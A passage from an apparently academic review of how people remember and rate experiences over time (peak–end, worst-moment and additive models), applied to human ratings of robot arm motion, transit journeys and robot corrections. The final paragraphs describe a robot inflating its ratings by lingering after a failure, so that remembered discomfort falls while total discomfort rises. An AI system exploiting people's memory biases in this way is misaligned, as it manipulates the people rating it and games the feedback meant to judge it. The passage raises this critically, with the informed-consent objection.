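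Competence ratings are also only loosely related to preferences over motion. People rating competence are judging an ability they expect to last, so it can be sensible for them to give recent evidence more weight. For example, an arm that starts well and then fails repeatedly may be breaking down. Someone could reason this way without misremembering anything or caring how a single movement ends.

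### Worst moments on public transport

Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann (2026), in *Which Moments Matter?*, collected ratings during 2,576 ordinary public transport journeys in Hamburg, Berlin and Tuttlingen. The journeys lasted 32 minutes on average. The 349 passengers used an app to rate how the journey was going every five minutes and to give an overall evaluation at the end.

The researchers then tested how well six summaries of the ratings predicted the overall evaluation. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for better models. AIC penalises extra parameters, but every model here had the same number.

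| Summary of the journey | AIC |
|---|---|
| Worst moment and end | 3,329.58 |
| End alone | 3,509.11 |
| Average of all moments | 3,767.97 |
| Worst moment alone | 3,857.95 |
| Most extreme moment and end (peak–end) | 3,920.37 |
| Duration | 5,844.33 |

Gaps of more than about ten usually count as strong evidence, so these are very large. The best summary explained 65% of the variation in passengers' evaluations. Here, the most extreme moment means the rating furthest from the journey's average, so it could be an unusually good one. Predictions based on the end alone got worse when that moment was added, but improved when the worst moment was added. Passengers seem to have given special weight to bad moments, rather than to intense moments of either kind.

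The final rating came shortly before the overall evaluation and used almost the same questions, so passengers may have repeated their last answer. Bosch and colleagues checked this by replacing the final rating with the one before it. The worst moment combined with this earlier rating still did better than the average (3,448.87). But the first of the eight questions in the overall evaluation asked how satisfied people were with the situation at the end of the journey, which still favours any summary that includes the end.

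By contrast, an earlier travel study by Abenoza and colleagues (2019) reported that averages weighted by duration predicted satisfaction better than the peak–end rule did. Passengers answered a single question afterwards to rate each leg of their journey. Bosch and colleagues suggest that people who look back over a whole leg are more likely to average their experience, while frequent ratings during the journey capture brief bad moments that a single rating of the leg would obscure.

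### What an extra effect of the worst moment rules out

The transport results seem harder to explain with an additive model than the robot-arm results, because weights that depend only on time cannot give extra importance to whichever moment is worst.

But the comparison does not rule out additive models. None of the six summaries was an average with more weight on recent moments, or a combination of the average and the end. Adding the worst moment may have improved on the end alone only because it gave the model some information about the rest of the journey. None of the summaries was a total either, and with journeys of 15 to 135 minutes a total can differ greatly from an average.

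The researchers also averaged the passengers' ratings without adjusting them. If a drop from 2 to 1 on the five-point scale feels much worse than a drop from 5 to 4, a sum of suitably adjusted ratings would also give bad moments extra weight. Squaring the discomfort figures in the cup handover has the same effect.

Repeating the bad moment would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose two handovers both end calmly and differ only in that one has a single lurch and the other has two equally bad ones. An additive model that gives each lurch the same penalty counts two lurches as twice as harmful as one, however steep the penalty. The worst-moment and peak–end rules score both handovers the same. On a real arm, researchers would also need to check that the second lurch felt as bad as the first, because people might get used to it or grow more nervous.

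Ratings of rides are more relevant to robot motion than ratings of competence, since discomfort can rise and fall during a ride as it can while watching a robot move. The results may apply quite well to someone who spends half an hour in a driverless car or a robotic wheelchair, but they apply less well to a two-second clip. Lim and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, people did not follow the peak–end rule in easy tasks that were free of distractions and put little strain on memory. Passengers also judged delays, crowding and connections, which have little to do with how a vehicle moves, and they rated one journey at a time instead of choosing between two. Taking two robot clips with the same opening and replacing it in both with a different one would test additivity more directly.

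### When people step in to correct a robot

People who correct a robot during a movement reveal something about their judgement before memory has much chance to change it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people, who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The researchers turned the moments before each correction into preferences, under two hypotheses about how the person's opinion changed:

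- Steady decline: each moment is worse than the one before it, until the person steps in.
- Peak and drop: the moments improve up to some point and then get worse until the person steps in.

Nobody observes where the peak is, so under the second hypothesis the learning algorithm had to estimate it for each movement. The researchers trained neural networks on each set of preferences and had them infer where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon the correction would come.

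The steady-decline model was better than the peak-and-drop model at both inferring the goal and predicting when people would step in. Its error in inferring the goal was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for peak and drop, on a measure where zero is perfect. In the most accurate of three training set-ups, its timing predictions were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds. Shuffling the order of the learned values made both models' predictions worse, so the sequence of moments carried information.

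The peak–end rule inspired the second hypothesis, but these results are only weak evidence against the rule because neither hypothesis is about how people combine moments into an overall judgement. The peak here is also a good moment, whereas in the cold-water experiment it was the worst. A steady decline could trigger a correction because dissatisfaction has accumulated, as an additive model would suggest, or because the latest moment is the worst so far and has crossed a limit. Distinguishing these explanations would require movements with the same worst moment but different amounts of mild trouble before it.

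Corrections, too, can reflect more than feelings. A person who expects the arm to hit something may step in while the movement still looks fine.

### Errors of memory or real preferences?

If people rate a handover by its worst moment and its end, a robot could aim for high ratings or for low discomfort throughout, and these goals can conflict. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue for the second. They distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, which is how people judge the episode later. They then ask how the instant utilities should combine into a total, and propose three axioms:

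- Adding a neutral stretch, which feels neither good nor bad, does not change the total.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

These axioms hold if and only if episodes rank by the sum over time (an integral in continuous time) of v(instant utility), where v never decreases and is zero for a neutral feeling. This total depends on how long the moments last but not on their order. Because v can be steep, very bad moments can count for much more than mild ones. A neutral moment must score zero, which fixes the zero point that comparisons of equally long clips leave undetermined.

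A sum over feelings can be right even when no sum over the positions of the arm is, because the feelings already include the effects of earlier events. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give this reason when they answer an apparent everyday counterexample to the third axiom. Whether a long walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They reply that the morning changes how the walk feels, and the instant utility of the walk already includes that change. In the same way, if a lurch makes a person more sensitive, the later steps of the handover feel worse and get higher discomfort scores.

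The cold-water experiment supports Kahneman and colleagues' view that remembered utility contains errors. On average, the students remembered the coldest moment of the long trial as less cold than that of the short trial, although the lowest temperature was the same in both. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that any student would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds in favour of slowly warming water. The students based their choices on a mistaken memory, and people almost always avoid the same mistake when they compare descriptions of the two trials directly.

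One reply is that the total should also count what the person experiences after the episode ends. Remembering is itself an experience, and a bad ending that leaves someone nervous around the robot for a week makes that week worse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin can accept this because their theory lets an episode include its aftermath. A safari, for example, can include the evenings spent showing the photographs. Counting the aftermath makes endings matter more while keeping the model additive.

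A stronger reply is that people care about more than how each moment feels. They may want a movement to end well, as they would a story or a piece of work, and accept some extra discomfort for it. The preference for improving sequences supports this reply, because people express it while planning, before there is an experience to misremember. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for such values. They say their theory applies only to outcomes for which a separate value judgement makes felt experience the right standard, and that not every outcome is of this kind.

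The evidence that people's preferences are mistaken is therefore strongest when one option contains all the discomfort of the other and more. It is much weaker when the options differ only in the order of events. A person who prefers a lurch halfway through a handover to the same lurch at the end is not choosing extra discomfort, and nobody has shown that such preferences disappear on reflection. Researchers could test this by showing people their own moment-by-moment ratings of both movements and asking them to choose again. If people still preferred the same movement, it would be hard to attribute their choice to a lapse of memory.

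The difference matters because a robot can improve its ratings by exploiting the error. Suppose a handover has discomforts of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the robot then stays beside the person for two more steps, with discomforts of 3 and 1. Total discomfort rises from 8 to 12, but the average of the worst and last moments falls from 8 to 4.5. Luebbers and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could prolong an interaction after a failure to soften the failure's effect on people's opinions. They also suggest making failures more prominent when people trust a robot too much.

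In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half the cases, without telling the patients. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, accepts that this can benefit patients' health but objects that they cannot give informed consent to pain they do not know about, and that telling them might remove the effect. The same objection applies to a robot that lingers to improve its rating, usually without any medical benefit to offset it.
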